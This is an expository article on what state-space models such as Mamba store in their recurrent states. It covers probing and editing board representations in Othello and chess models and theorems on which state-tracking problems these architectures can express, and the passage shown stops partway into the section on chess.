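# World-state, entity and position representations in the hidden states of state-space models

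## What does a state-space model store as it reads a sequence?

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, audio, DNA or the moves of a game. It reads one token at a time, where a token is a unit of the sequence, such as a fragment of a word, a character or a chess move. It stores information about earlier tokens in a block of numbers whose size stays fixed as the sequence grows. Most large language models are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier token and use an operation called attention to look up those records at each step. SSMs became competitive with transformers on text when Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the current token control how the block changes. Their model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Developers have since combined layers of its successor, Mamba-2, with attention layers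 in large hybrid models (Lahoti, Li et al., *Mamba-3*, 2026).

State tracking is the task of working out the current situation after a sequence of changes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example in which five people each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then Alice and Carl trade. An SSM that still gives the right answer after ten trades must have stored enough information to determine it, and a natural guess is that its hidden state represents the current situation.

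The term "state space" comes from control theory, where a state is any set of internal quantities that a process carries from one moment to the next, whether or not they describe the outside world. This section therefore distinguishes the *recurrent state*, which is the block of numbers inside the network, from the *world state*, which is the situation that results from the events in the sequence, such as who holds which coin or which piece stands on which square. Whether the recurrent state contains the world state is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the numbers change at each token.

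### The recurrence

In the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, an SSM layer computes

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

In the simplest case, the input x_t at step t is a single number, and the recurrent state h_t is a column of N numbers. The N × N transition matrix A_t determines how the old state contributes to the new one, and the N numbers in B_t determine how much of the input is added to each entry of the state. The output y_t, or readout, is a sum of the state's entries weighted by the N numbers in C_t. In practice, a layer receives a vector and runs a copy of this recurrence for each coordinate, or channel.

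Merrill and colleagues also write the state out as a sum over the past:

h_t = the sum, over all j up to t, of (A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

Token j's contribution to the current state is therefore the term B_j x_j added when it arrived, multiplied by every transition since. Within one layer, the new term B_t x_t depends only on the layer's current input, not on the previous state h_(t-1). For a write to depend on what the model has already stored, that information must be read out of a lower layer and passed to the input of a higher one.

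### Mamba's version of the update

Earlier SSMs such as S4 used the same A, B and C for every token. Gu and Dao showed the limitation of this with a task in which a model has to memorise certain tokens placed at random intervals among filler. A plain S4 layer scored 18.3%. When they made the parameters depend on the current token, and changed nothing else, the score rose to 97.0%.

Mamba computes B_t, C_t and a positive step size Δ_t from the current token, with a separate step size for each channel. The update is

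h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

so that exp(Δ_t A) plays the part of A_t in the general formula. (Gu and Dao's paper gives a slightly more complicated expression for the write. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code uses the plain product Δ_t B_t.) The matrix A is diagonal, its entries are negative, and training fixes it once for all tokens. Each entry of the state thus has a decay factor of its own, which always lies between 0 and 1.

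The step size has two effects at once. A large Δ_t pushes the decay factors towards 0 and makes the write strong, so the layer drops its past in favour of the current token. With a Δ_t near 0 the decay factors stay close to 1 and the write almost vanishes, which lets the layer pass over a filler token with its contents intact. For a state with a single entry, Gu and Dao show that their formula reduces to

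h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the token determines. This is the gate of older recurrent networks. Whatever share the new input gets comes out of the old content.

A small example shows the trade-off. One channel has a two-number state that starts at (0, 0). The diagonal of A is −1 and −0.1, so the first entry fades quickly and the second slowly.

| Token | Δ_t | x_t | B_t | Decay factors | State afterwards |
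|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a fact to keep | 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.368, 0.905 | (2, 0) |
| 2: filler | 0.01 | 3 | (1, 1) | 0.990, 0.999 | (2.010, 0.030) |
| 3: another fact | 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0.368, 0.905 | (0.739, −0.973) |

Token 2 has the largest input of the three but adds very little to the state because its step size is tiny. Token 3 writes only to the second entry, but the first entry still falls from 2.010 to 0.739 because the step size used to write the new fact also controls decay across the whole channel. If C_3 is (1, 0), the readout is 0.739, of which 0.728 comes from token 1 and 0.011 from the filler. If token 1 had written to the slow entry, about 90% of its value would have survived the same two steps, compared with 36% in the fast entry. A trained model can therefore store long-lived facts in slow entries, or spread facts over channels so that a strong write in one does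 not affect the others.

The example also shows that the update can shrink an entry and add to it, but the transition alone cannot move one entry's content into another or flip an entry's sign. This restriction affects which state-tracking problems the architecture can solve. Later versions changed the transition. Mamba-2 simplifies it further, to one decay factor for all N entries, and the resulting speed makes much larger states practical. Mamba-3 adds rotations that mix pairs of entries by an angle the token determines.

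The recurrence is one part of a larger block. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the order of operations in Mamba-2, and the original Mamba uses much the same order. First, a short convolution blends each channel's current input with its last few inputs. The block then decays and updates the state and computes the readout. Next, it multiplies the readout by a gate, a set of factors computed from the current token, and projects the result back to the model's ordinary width. The gate acts only on the output, so it can suppress a channel at one token without changing the recurrent state behind that channel.

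### Where a world state could sit

Suppose a state-space model has read forty moves of a board game and some part of it stores the current position. One candidate is the recurrent state. Each layer has its own recurrent state, which it updates at each token and carries forward to the next. Different layers may store different things, such as recent moves in a lower layer and the squares those moves changed in a higher one.

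The convolution also has a memory, but a much shorter one. EasyDeL, a software library for running such models, caches a convolution state and an SSM state for each layer, in place of the per-token records that a transformer needs. The example in its documentation uses a convolution four tokens wide, which covers the current token and the three before it, too few to track a chess board. But a stack of 29 such convolutions can pass along information from up to 87 tokens back without using a recurrent state. In a model that reads chess notation character by character, 87 tokens cover a fair number of moves.

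The model also has a residual stream, a vector that passes up through the layers at a single token. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own result. The stream has no direct connection to the next token, where a new stream starts from that token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input). Information from earlier tokens can enter the new stream only through some layer's convolution or readout.

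Evidence about the residual stream is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about the recurrent state, and vice versa. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the content of a square from a model's activations, and finds the board in the residual stream. The layers up to that point have produced the board, but they may equally have stored it or stored a list of moves and recomputed the board at this token. A board could also be stored in a recurrent state and leave little trace in the residual stream, because the readout reduces the N numbers in each channel to one, using weights C_t that change from token to token, and the gate can then suppress that number.

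The residual stream is also easier to record than the recurrent state. Gu and Dao's fast implementation computes the recurrent state in the graphics processor's on-chip memory and writes only the outputs back to main memory, so recording the intermediate states takes extra work. The term "hidden state" can also be confusing, because Lahoti and colleagues use it for h_t, while people who work on transformers commonly use it for the residual stream.

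### Rereading and keeping

A transformer also has a residual stream at each token, but has no equivalent of h_t. Instead, it keeps a cache of the keys and values that attention uses, and this cache grows with the text. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024), in *Jamba*, count the "lack of a single summary state" among the transformer's drawbacks, because every new token requires a computation over the entire context. For a context of 256,000 tokens, they put the cache at 128 gigabytes for the 6.7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 4 gigabytes for Jamba, a much larger hybrid in which only one layer in eight uses attention.

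The difference also affects what information is available for state tracking. A transformer can compute the chess position after move forty directly from all forty moves, without ever having stored the position after move thirty-nine. An SSM can use only what it has kept in its states and convolution windows. If these no longer contain the fact that a bishop left its square at move twelve, later computation can recover it only by inferring it from other moves.

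Gu and Dao describe the same contrast in terms of compression: attention does not compress its context at all, while a recurrent model is limited by how well its state compresses the context. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. A state with b bits of usable capacity can take at most 2^b distinguishable values. If there are more possible strings than that, at least two must lead to the same state, and the model will copy at least one of them wrongly. In their experiments, pretrained transformers were also far better than SSMs at retrieving information from the context.

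Tracking a board game is easier for a state-space model than copying text, because the text can grow without limit while a 64-square board stays the same size throughout the game.

### Is the state large enough?

Storing the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard takes at most 64 × log2(13), or about 237 bits, because each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. The true figure is lower, since most arrangements can never arise. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark in which models have to output the exact position after every move, adds eleven labels for the side to move, castling rights, en passant captures and the move counters. These take at most about 42 more bits. An Othello board needs at most 64 × log2(3), or about 101 bits, because each square is empty, black or white.

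*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, by HaileyStormC, trains a 50-million-parameter Mamba on game transcripts. The model has 29 layers, a width of 512 and a state dimension N of 32. With the expansion factor of 2 that Gu and Dao use throughout, each layer has 2 × 512 = 1,024 channels, and each channel stores 32 numbers. The state therefore holds 32,768 numbers per layer and 950,272 across the whole model, compared with 512 in the residual stream at any one layer.

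A single layer therefore has about 138 numbers for every bit of the chessboard, and more than 320 for every bit of an Othello board. Not all of this capacity is usable, because entries decay, later tokens overwrite earlier ones, and the model must also store other things, such as its place in the notation. Raw size is still unlikely to be the obstacle, since one layer could hold either board even if each number reliably carried only a hundredth of a bit.

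A fixed-size state does not force the model to build a board, either, because a game of a hundred single moves can be stored as a list of moves. Walker and Lyons encode a move as one of 20,480 combinations of source square, target square and promotion, or about 14.3 bits, so the whole game takes roughly 1,430 bits. The same layer could hold that list many times over.

The hard part is updating the position. In Walker and Lyons's notation, the move d3c4 doesn't include the piece's identity. To apply the move, a model has to identify the piece on d3, put it on c4 in place of whatever was there, clear d3 and leave the other 62 squares unchanged. A Mamba layer can fade the entries in its state and add a write that depends on its current input, so the layers below have to supply the piece's identity in that input. The model also has to get every move right, because it builds each position from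 the previous one.

Walker and Lyons have some evidence that models differ in how well they update a stored position after each move. They trained several recurrent architectures, including Mamba-3, to predict the correct position at every move. At about 8 million parameters, these models already reproduced positions from human games almost perfectly. On random legal games of the same lengths, Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on model size. This gap is only suggestive, because the two architectures differ in more than the transition and their parameter counts do not match exactly. But it is consistent with the storage arithmetic, since a few hundred bits fit easily into the state of even a small SSM. The open question is whether the update rule can keep those bits correct from one move to the next.

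## How can one tell whether a model represents the state of the world?

Walker and Lyons could check their models' boards square by square because they had trained the models to output them. A model trained only to predict the next move never outputs a board, so researchers have to look for one in its activations. They train probes to predict the board from the activations, and they edit the activations to see whether the model's moves change to match the edited board. The best-known results from both methods come from transformers trained on Othello and chess, and SSM results are compared with them.

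### Reading one square

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in an unbroken line between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change squares some distance away.

Let x be the vector of activations at one layer after some move. In the Othello model described below, x has 512 numbers. A linear probe for one square computes

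p(x) = softmax(W x)

where W is a 3 × 512 table of weights with one row for each label: black, white or empty. The product W x gives three scores z_1, z_2 and z_3, and the softmax turns them into probabilities: label k gets exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)). To train the probe, researchers run the finished model on games whose boards they know and adjust W until the right labels get high probabilities. The model's own weights stay fixed. Then they test the probe on new games.

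A linear probe can only weigh and add the numbers in x, so it has little capacity to work out a board by itself. A nonlinear probe has an intermediate layer:

p(x) = softmax(W_1 ReLU(W_2 x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features, such as "one or the other but not both". It also makes a good score harder to interpret, because the probe may be computing part of what the researcher credits to the model.

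### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the model never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

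Li and colleagues then probed the residual stream. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

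To find out whether the model used this board, they edited it. They picked a square, chose a new content for it, and shifted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new board:

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α is the step size. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The result on unreachable boards is more impressive, because the model had never trained on a game that passed through one.

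Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the need for nonlinear probes puzzled him because he expected networks to store features as directions in activation space. He found a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. The model was labelling discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

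Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model with two sets of labels. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy with "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

### Why a black/white probe fails

Suppose the model stores a single number s for the square D3, equal to +1 if the disc there belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc stays on D3 for two positions in a row. With Black to move, s is +1. Black plays elsewhere, it is White's turn, and s is now −1 although the disc hasn't changed. For a white disc the signs are the other way round:

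| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc on D3 | s = +1 | s = −1 |
| White disc on D3 | s = −1 | s = +1 |

A value of +1 therefore occurs with a black disc as often as with a white one, so a probe given only s can predict the colour no better than chance.

A linear probe can't determine a disc's colour even if it is also given whose turn it is as an input. Let s be +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe computes a score a·s + b·p + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. But the scores of the two white cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, and no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can determine the colour, because ReLU(s + p)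 + ReLU(−s − p) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned a combination like this. When he trained linear probes on only the odd or only the even moves, which fixes p, they were almost perfectly accurate.

The failed probe still scores 75% because an empty square is empty for both players. Averaged over a 60-move game, about 46% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all of them and guessed at random which player held each of the others would be right on about 73% of squares.

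The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of following a gradient. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 with no edit. It is reassuring that simple vector addition works, because gradient descent can push activations somewhere the model would never normally go.

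### From Othello to chess

Random Othello games are an easy case because the data are unlimited and the moves involve no strategy. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, read as text one character at a time. His linear probes gave each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Because of the result on Othello, he trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes on the 16-layer model labelled 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights.

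Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, without changing the game text. He then sampled new moves and checked them against a board without the piece. In the 16-layer model, 92% were legal, up from 40.5% without the edit. Deleting a pawn on c2 had the side effect of making the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

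The layer where probes read the board best varies between networks. In Karvonen's 8-layer model the probes were most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer model reached similar accuracy only at layer 12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Othello: in deeper models the board generally becomes easier to read from layer to layer, and edits start to influence the predicted move about halfway through the layers. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the board.

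### What does an accurate probe prove?

A probe with 99% accuracy sounds conclusive, but some of that accuracy may be available without any board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to measure how much. The *floor* is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, with no access to the model. The *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows, and the gap between the two is the *headroom*. A probe's score then becomes

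share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling on accuracy is 1, since the moves determine the board. The floor depends on how much the description includes. Garg's classifiers got 62% of squares right from the square's location and the move number alone. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66%. His richest description, which gave about 80%, also records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Any accuracy above this floor has to come from computing flips, which make the Othello board hard to track.

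Garg trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT and compared them with the placement floor:

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom | Nonlinear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a classifier that has never seen the model and ignores flips. Its accuracy of 0.74 is therefore no evidence that the model represents the board, even though always guessing "empty" scores only 0.46. The linear mine/theirs probe closes almost all of the gap between that classifier and perfect accuracy. Garg also gave linear probes the placement description and the model's activations together. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for black and white (0.768 without them, 0.767 with them), but raised it from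 0.808 to 0.989 for mine and theirs.

The 45% for the nonlinear black/white probe probably understates what the model contains, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions and describes the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 91% of the headroom above a floor of 80%, although the test games were different.

Karvonen's chess result uses a different baseline, a probe trained on a random network, which scored 74.7% against 99.6% for the trained model. A random network scrambles the input, so its probe may miss patterns that are obvious in the text. The notation "Nf3" names both a knight and the square where it lands, and a classifier that recorded the last piece to land on each square would label much of the board correctly. A baseline that used the text directly would therefore probably score well above 74.7%.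 Karvonen's 99.6% could still reflect some real tracking of the board, but the 25-point gap overstates how much.

The same problem affects claims about language models. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of New York City places from the activations of Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model. Garg found that a classifier given only the spelling of the place names explained 33% of the variation in coordinates. The probes explained 22% for the smaller Llama-2 model and 36% for the larger one, so their results are not evidence of an internal map of the city.

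Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, since a model could encode a game board accurately without using it to choose moves. Testing for use requires editing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. In Othello-GPT, the two kinds of evidence agree, since the directions that let a probe beat the baseline are also the ones that change the model's moves when edited.

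### A bag of heuristics

Even if a board representation passes both tests, the model may compute it with many local rules, each often but not always right, and have no general procedure for flipping discs. This is the "bag of heuristics" reading of Othello-GPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule from earlier work on the model. If A4 has just been played and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other neurons then have to outweigh it.

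Shortcuts like this are to be expected in a transformer. Nanda and colleagues point out that computing an Othello board the obvious way, by applying the latest flips to the previous board, would take a transformer one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has only eight. The model still represents which discs have just flipped. Linear probes detect them well, and subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc cut the errors on the correspondingly edited board from 1.686 to 0.486.

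Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the latest flips, using decision trees at most four questions deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the model's predictions largely intact, while removing them seriously damaged the predictions. The effects were also specific. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, they switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

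The heuristics reading still requires the model to represent the board, because the rules in layer 5 mostly convert a board into legal moves. But it undermines the inference from "the model has an accurate board" to "the model has learned how Othello works". A collection of local rules can be almost perfect on ordinary games and fail on rare positions, and a probe tested on ordinary games would not reveal those failures.

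The model may also find legal moves without relying on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares remain and most of them are legal, cruder cues may be enough. But edits to the represented board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model was still using it. The inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a model on small tasks defined on the board, tests more directly whether a model generalises by the board or by something cruder.

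### Probing a recurrent model

All of these probes and edits targeted a transformer's residual stream. In an SSM, one can also probe or edit the recurrent state, though probing it has its own problems.

One difficulty is the size of the recurrent state. In the chess Mamba described earlier, one layer's state contains 32,768 numbers, so a 13-label linear probe needs 425,984 weights per square, compared with 6,656 for the residual stream. With 10,000 training positions, the probe would have more inputs than examples and could usually fit any labels, including random ones. Only accuracy on new games is therefore meaningful, and researchers may need to compress the state before probing it.

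The recurrent state may also contain a list of moves. A linear probe could extract from such a list who placed a disc where, and score close to Garg's placement floor even if the model had not computed any flips. For a recurrent state, the floor therefore roughly separates a stored game record from a stored board. Even a probe that scores above the floor may find a board that the model cannot read out at that token, because the probe can freely combine all 32,768 numbers in the state, while the layer's own readout returns one number per channel.

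The choice of labels also needs rethinking. To keep a disc labelled "mine" or "yours" in its recurrent state, a model has to flip the sign of the stored number at every move. Mamba's decay factors cannot do that, so to get from +1 to −1 the layer would have to write a new value between −1 and −2, and it would need information from lower layers about what was on the square. Storing the disc as black or white is much simpler, because the decay factor can stay near 1 and the layer needs to write nothing until the disc flips. The readout could then convert black and white into mine and yours, because it multiplies the state by C_t, which can change sign with the player to move if the layer's input carries that information. A Mamba could therefore have absolute colours in its recurrent state and relative colours in its residual stream. This is an inference from the update rule, not an experimental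 result, but it is a good reason to try both sets of labels on both the recurrent state and the residual stream.

### Editing a recurrent model

Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit at several layers of a transformer, because when they edited only one layer, the next layer sometimes changed the disc back. Later layers use attention to look up earlier tokens, which still carry information about the original board.

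An SSM has the same difficulty in another form. Suppose a researcher edits the residual stream after layer 10 of a 29-layer Mamba at move twenty, so that a black disc on D3 reads as white. Layers 11 to 29 receive the edited stream, so the model's next prediction can change, just as a transformer's can. But the residual stream is not carried over to the next token, so at move twenty-one the edit persists only in the recurrent states of layers 11 to 29 and in their convolutions, which retain the last few tokens. The edit leaves the recurrent states of layers 1 to 10 unchanged. If one of those states encodes the board, it will supply the old colour of D3 at the next move.

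The alternative is to edit the recurrent state itself, replacing h_t with h_t + δ. The recurrence makes the later effect easy to calculate. After k more tokens, the edited layer's state differs from the unedited one by

A_(t+k) … A_(t+2) A_(t+1) δ

This is exact as long as the later tokens are the same in both runs, because the layer's inputs come from the layers below it, which the edit never reaches. How long the edit lasts depends on which entries it changes. With the decay factors from the worked example in the previous section and a step size of 1 at every token, the slow entry would keep 37% of the edit after ten tokens and the fast entry less than 0.01%. An edit may therefore disappear only because the researcher made it in a fast entry. It could also appear to fail if the researcher makes it after the layer has computed its readout for the current token, because it then cannot affect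 predictions until the next token.

This persistence allows a more demanding test than any of the transformer experiments above. A researcher could change one disc in the recurrent state, let the game continue for several moves without further edits, and compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, updated by the rules of Othello. If the model stores a board and updates it, the changed disc should continue to affect its predictions, including through later flips. If it stores the moves and recomputes the board from them each time, the original disc should return at the next move.

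## Which state-tracking problems can these architectures express?

A probe can find an up-to-date board state only if the architecture can compute one. Several theorems establish which kinds of update an SSM can track without error on sequences of any length. The results depend mainly on the transition matrix, but also on the number of layers and the numerical precision.

### Word problems

A light switch allows two actions, flipping it (1) and leaving it alone (0). Any sequence of these actions has the same effect as one of them. For example, the three flips in 1, 0, 1, 1 amount to one flip. The *word problem* is to find that equivalent action, given the sequence. If every action has an action that undoes it, the actions form a *group*. The word problem for the light switch is called parity, because the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

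The hardest example in Merrill and colleagues is tracking permutations of five objects, which form a group of 120 elements called S5. Given a sequence of swaps, such as balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the task is to work out where every ball ends up. Storing the answer takes only one bit for parity and less than seven bits for S5, so the difficulty in both cases is updating the state rather than storing it.

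### Parity by hand

An SSM whose state is a single number can solve parity if its transition may be negative. Write the recurrence as

h_t = a(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t)

and start from h_0 = 0. Setting a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0 makes a 0 leave the state unchanged. Setting a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1 makes a 1 turn h into 1 − h. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 the state goes through 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means "odd". This construction, from Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, works at any length, and its state only ever takes two values.

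Mamba can't use it, because exp(Δ_t A) is always positive. To see why no other setting helps, feed the model nothing but 1s. The transition and the write are then the same at every step, say α and β, and as long as α isn't exactly 1,

h_t = c + α^t (h_0 − c), where c = β / (1 − α)

With α between 0 and 1, the state approaches c from one side and never alternates. For α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and h_0 = 0, the state after t tokens is 1 − 0.9^t, so the first three values are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. A readout rounded to three decimal places is 1.000 from the 73rd token onwards, while the correct answer keeps switching between odd and even.

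With α = 1 the state could count the 1s instead. But a count up to t needs about log2(t + 1) bits, and the readout must determine whether a large number is odd, which is hard for the usual functions in a neural network. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that neither approach works at fixed precision, where numbers have a fixed number of binary digits after the point and any number before it. Each layer rescales its output to a standard size, so even a growing state produces an output that settles to a constant. The next layer then receives a constant input and the same argument applies to it, so no number of layers with non-negative transitions can solve parity at every length.

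Negative entries help only if the transition also depends on the token. The older SSM S4 may have negative or complex entries, but it applies the same ones at every token, so a 0 flips or rotates the state just as a 1 does. Sarrof and colleagues prove that such models also fail at parity, at least when every entry rotates the state by a rational number of degrees. Their proof uses inputs made of blocks, each a single 1 followed by W − 1 zeros, with W chosen so that every entry's rotation adds up to a whole number of full circles over W steps. Each block therefore adds no net rotation, and the output eventually stops depending on whether the number of blocks, and so the number of 1s, is odd.

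### Negative and complex eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues extend the condition to matrices that aren't diagonal by stating it in terms of eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix multiplies particular vectors. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, and those of a rotation in the plane are usually complex numbers. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a fixed-precision model can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one layer has a transition with a negative or complex eigenvalue. For Mamba, they propose replacing each decay factor s with 2s − 1, so that the entries range from −1 to 1 with no extra computation.

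Negative entries still don't let a model count modulo 3, that is, report the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3. On a long string of 1s, a layer with real eigenvalues ends up alternating between at most two distinguishable states, but the task needs three. More generally, Grazzi and colleagues prove that unless m is a power of two, counting modulo m requires a layer in which some product of transition matrices has a complex eigenvalue. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, so layers with such transitions don't meet this requirement.

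Powers of two are an exception because layers can carry, as in binary addition. To count modulo 4, the lower layer flips at every 1, and the upper layer flips whenever the lower one returns from 1 to 0. Each layer needs only the transitions 1 and −1.

### What Mamba can do by overwriting

A non-negative transition is well suited to replacing one value with another. If a(x) = 0 and b(x) is the new value, the layer erases its old content and stores the new value. If a(x) = 1 and b(x) = 0, it keeps its current content. Mamba's decay factors only approach 0 and 1, but at finite precision they round to exactly 0 when the step size is very large and exactly 1 when it is very small.

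Sarrof and colleagues use this to solve a memory task in which an instruction to write, read or ignore precedes each bit. The bit after a "read" must equal the bit after the most recent "write". In their two-layer solution, the lower layer stores the latest instruction, and the upper layer overwrites its content with the current bit if that instruction was "write". The stored bit does not decay between writes, so the solution works for sequences of any length.

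It also generalises to *regular languages*, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. At fixed precision, non-negative SSMs can handle a regular language if and only if it is *star-free*. A star-free language can be defined from individual symbols using concatenation, "and", "or" and "not", without an operator for "repeat any number of times". For example, the empty string, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on form a star-free language, because the non-empty ones are exactly the strings that start with 0, end with 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11. A regular language is not star-free exactly when recognising it involves counting modulo some number, as with the set of strings that have an even number of 1s.

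To show that SSMs can model any star-free language, the proof uses a classical result from automata theory that a chain of simple machines can recognise any such language. Each machine stores only the last symbol it received from some set and passes that stored symbol to the next machine. One SSM layer can simulate one machine, and an extra layer between machines supplies the previous stored symbol. At every step, the resulting model outputs the set of permitted next symbols, which in a board game would be the legal moves.

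Othello is partly an overwriting task. When Black moves, every disc that flips becomes black, so a layer that stores absolute colours can overwrite the old colour without reading it or counting flips. Storing "mine" and "yours" would be harder, because each move changes the label of every disc already on the board that it doesn't flip, and tracking those changes is a parity problem. Which discs a move flips depends on the current board as well as the move, so the layers below have to supply the board state.

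### Mamba as a shallow circuit

Parity is one of the easiest word problems, and S5 is one of the hardest. Complexity theorists measure the difference with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Each input length n has its own circuit, and the circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The gates can take any number of inputs, and include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. Threshold gates let a circuit count the 1s in its input, so parity is in TC0. The circuits for NC1 use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody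 has proved it.

S5 is in NC1 because a circuit can multiply permutations in pairs. For example, it reduces 1,024 permutations to 512, then 256, and reaches a single one after ten rounds. Barrington proved in 1989 that S5 is also NC1-complete, which means very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a sequence of permutations. A constant-depth circuit for S5 would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0.

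Merrill and colleagues show that Mamba is in TC0, even though its recurrence looks sequential. Their proof uses the formula given earlier, which expresses the state as a sum of past writes, each multiplied by every transition since. This sum can be computed without first computing h_(t-1). Mamba's transitions are diagonal, so each product of matrices reduces to separate products of numbers, one for each entry of the state. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n numbers and add n numbers, so one layer needs only constant depth, as does any fixed number of layers. S4's transition never changes, so its products are powers of a single matrix, which such circuits can also compute.

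If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe, then no S4 or Mamba model of fixed depth can solve S5 at every length. The same limit applies to transformers. Merrill and colleagues let the number of bits per value grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, whereas the parity proof keeps it fixed. They also assume that rounding errors don't make the sum differ from the step-by-step recurrence. An ordinary recurrent network can solve S5 with one layer because it applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step. Its state is therefore not a simple sum, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

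### From permutations to chess

Tracking a chess position is at least as hard as S5 if each move is written only as a source square and a target square. In Merrill and colleagues' version of the task, the input is a starting board and a list of these moves. The output is the final board, or a null result if any move is illegal.

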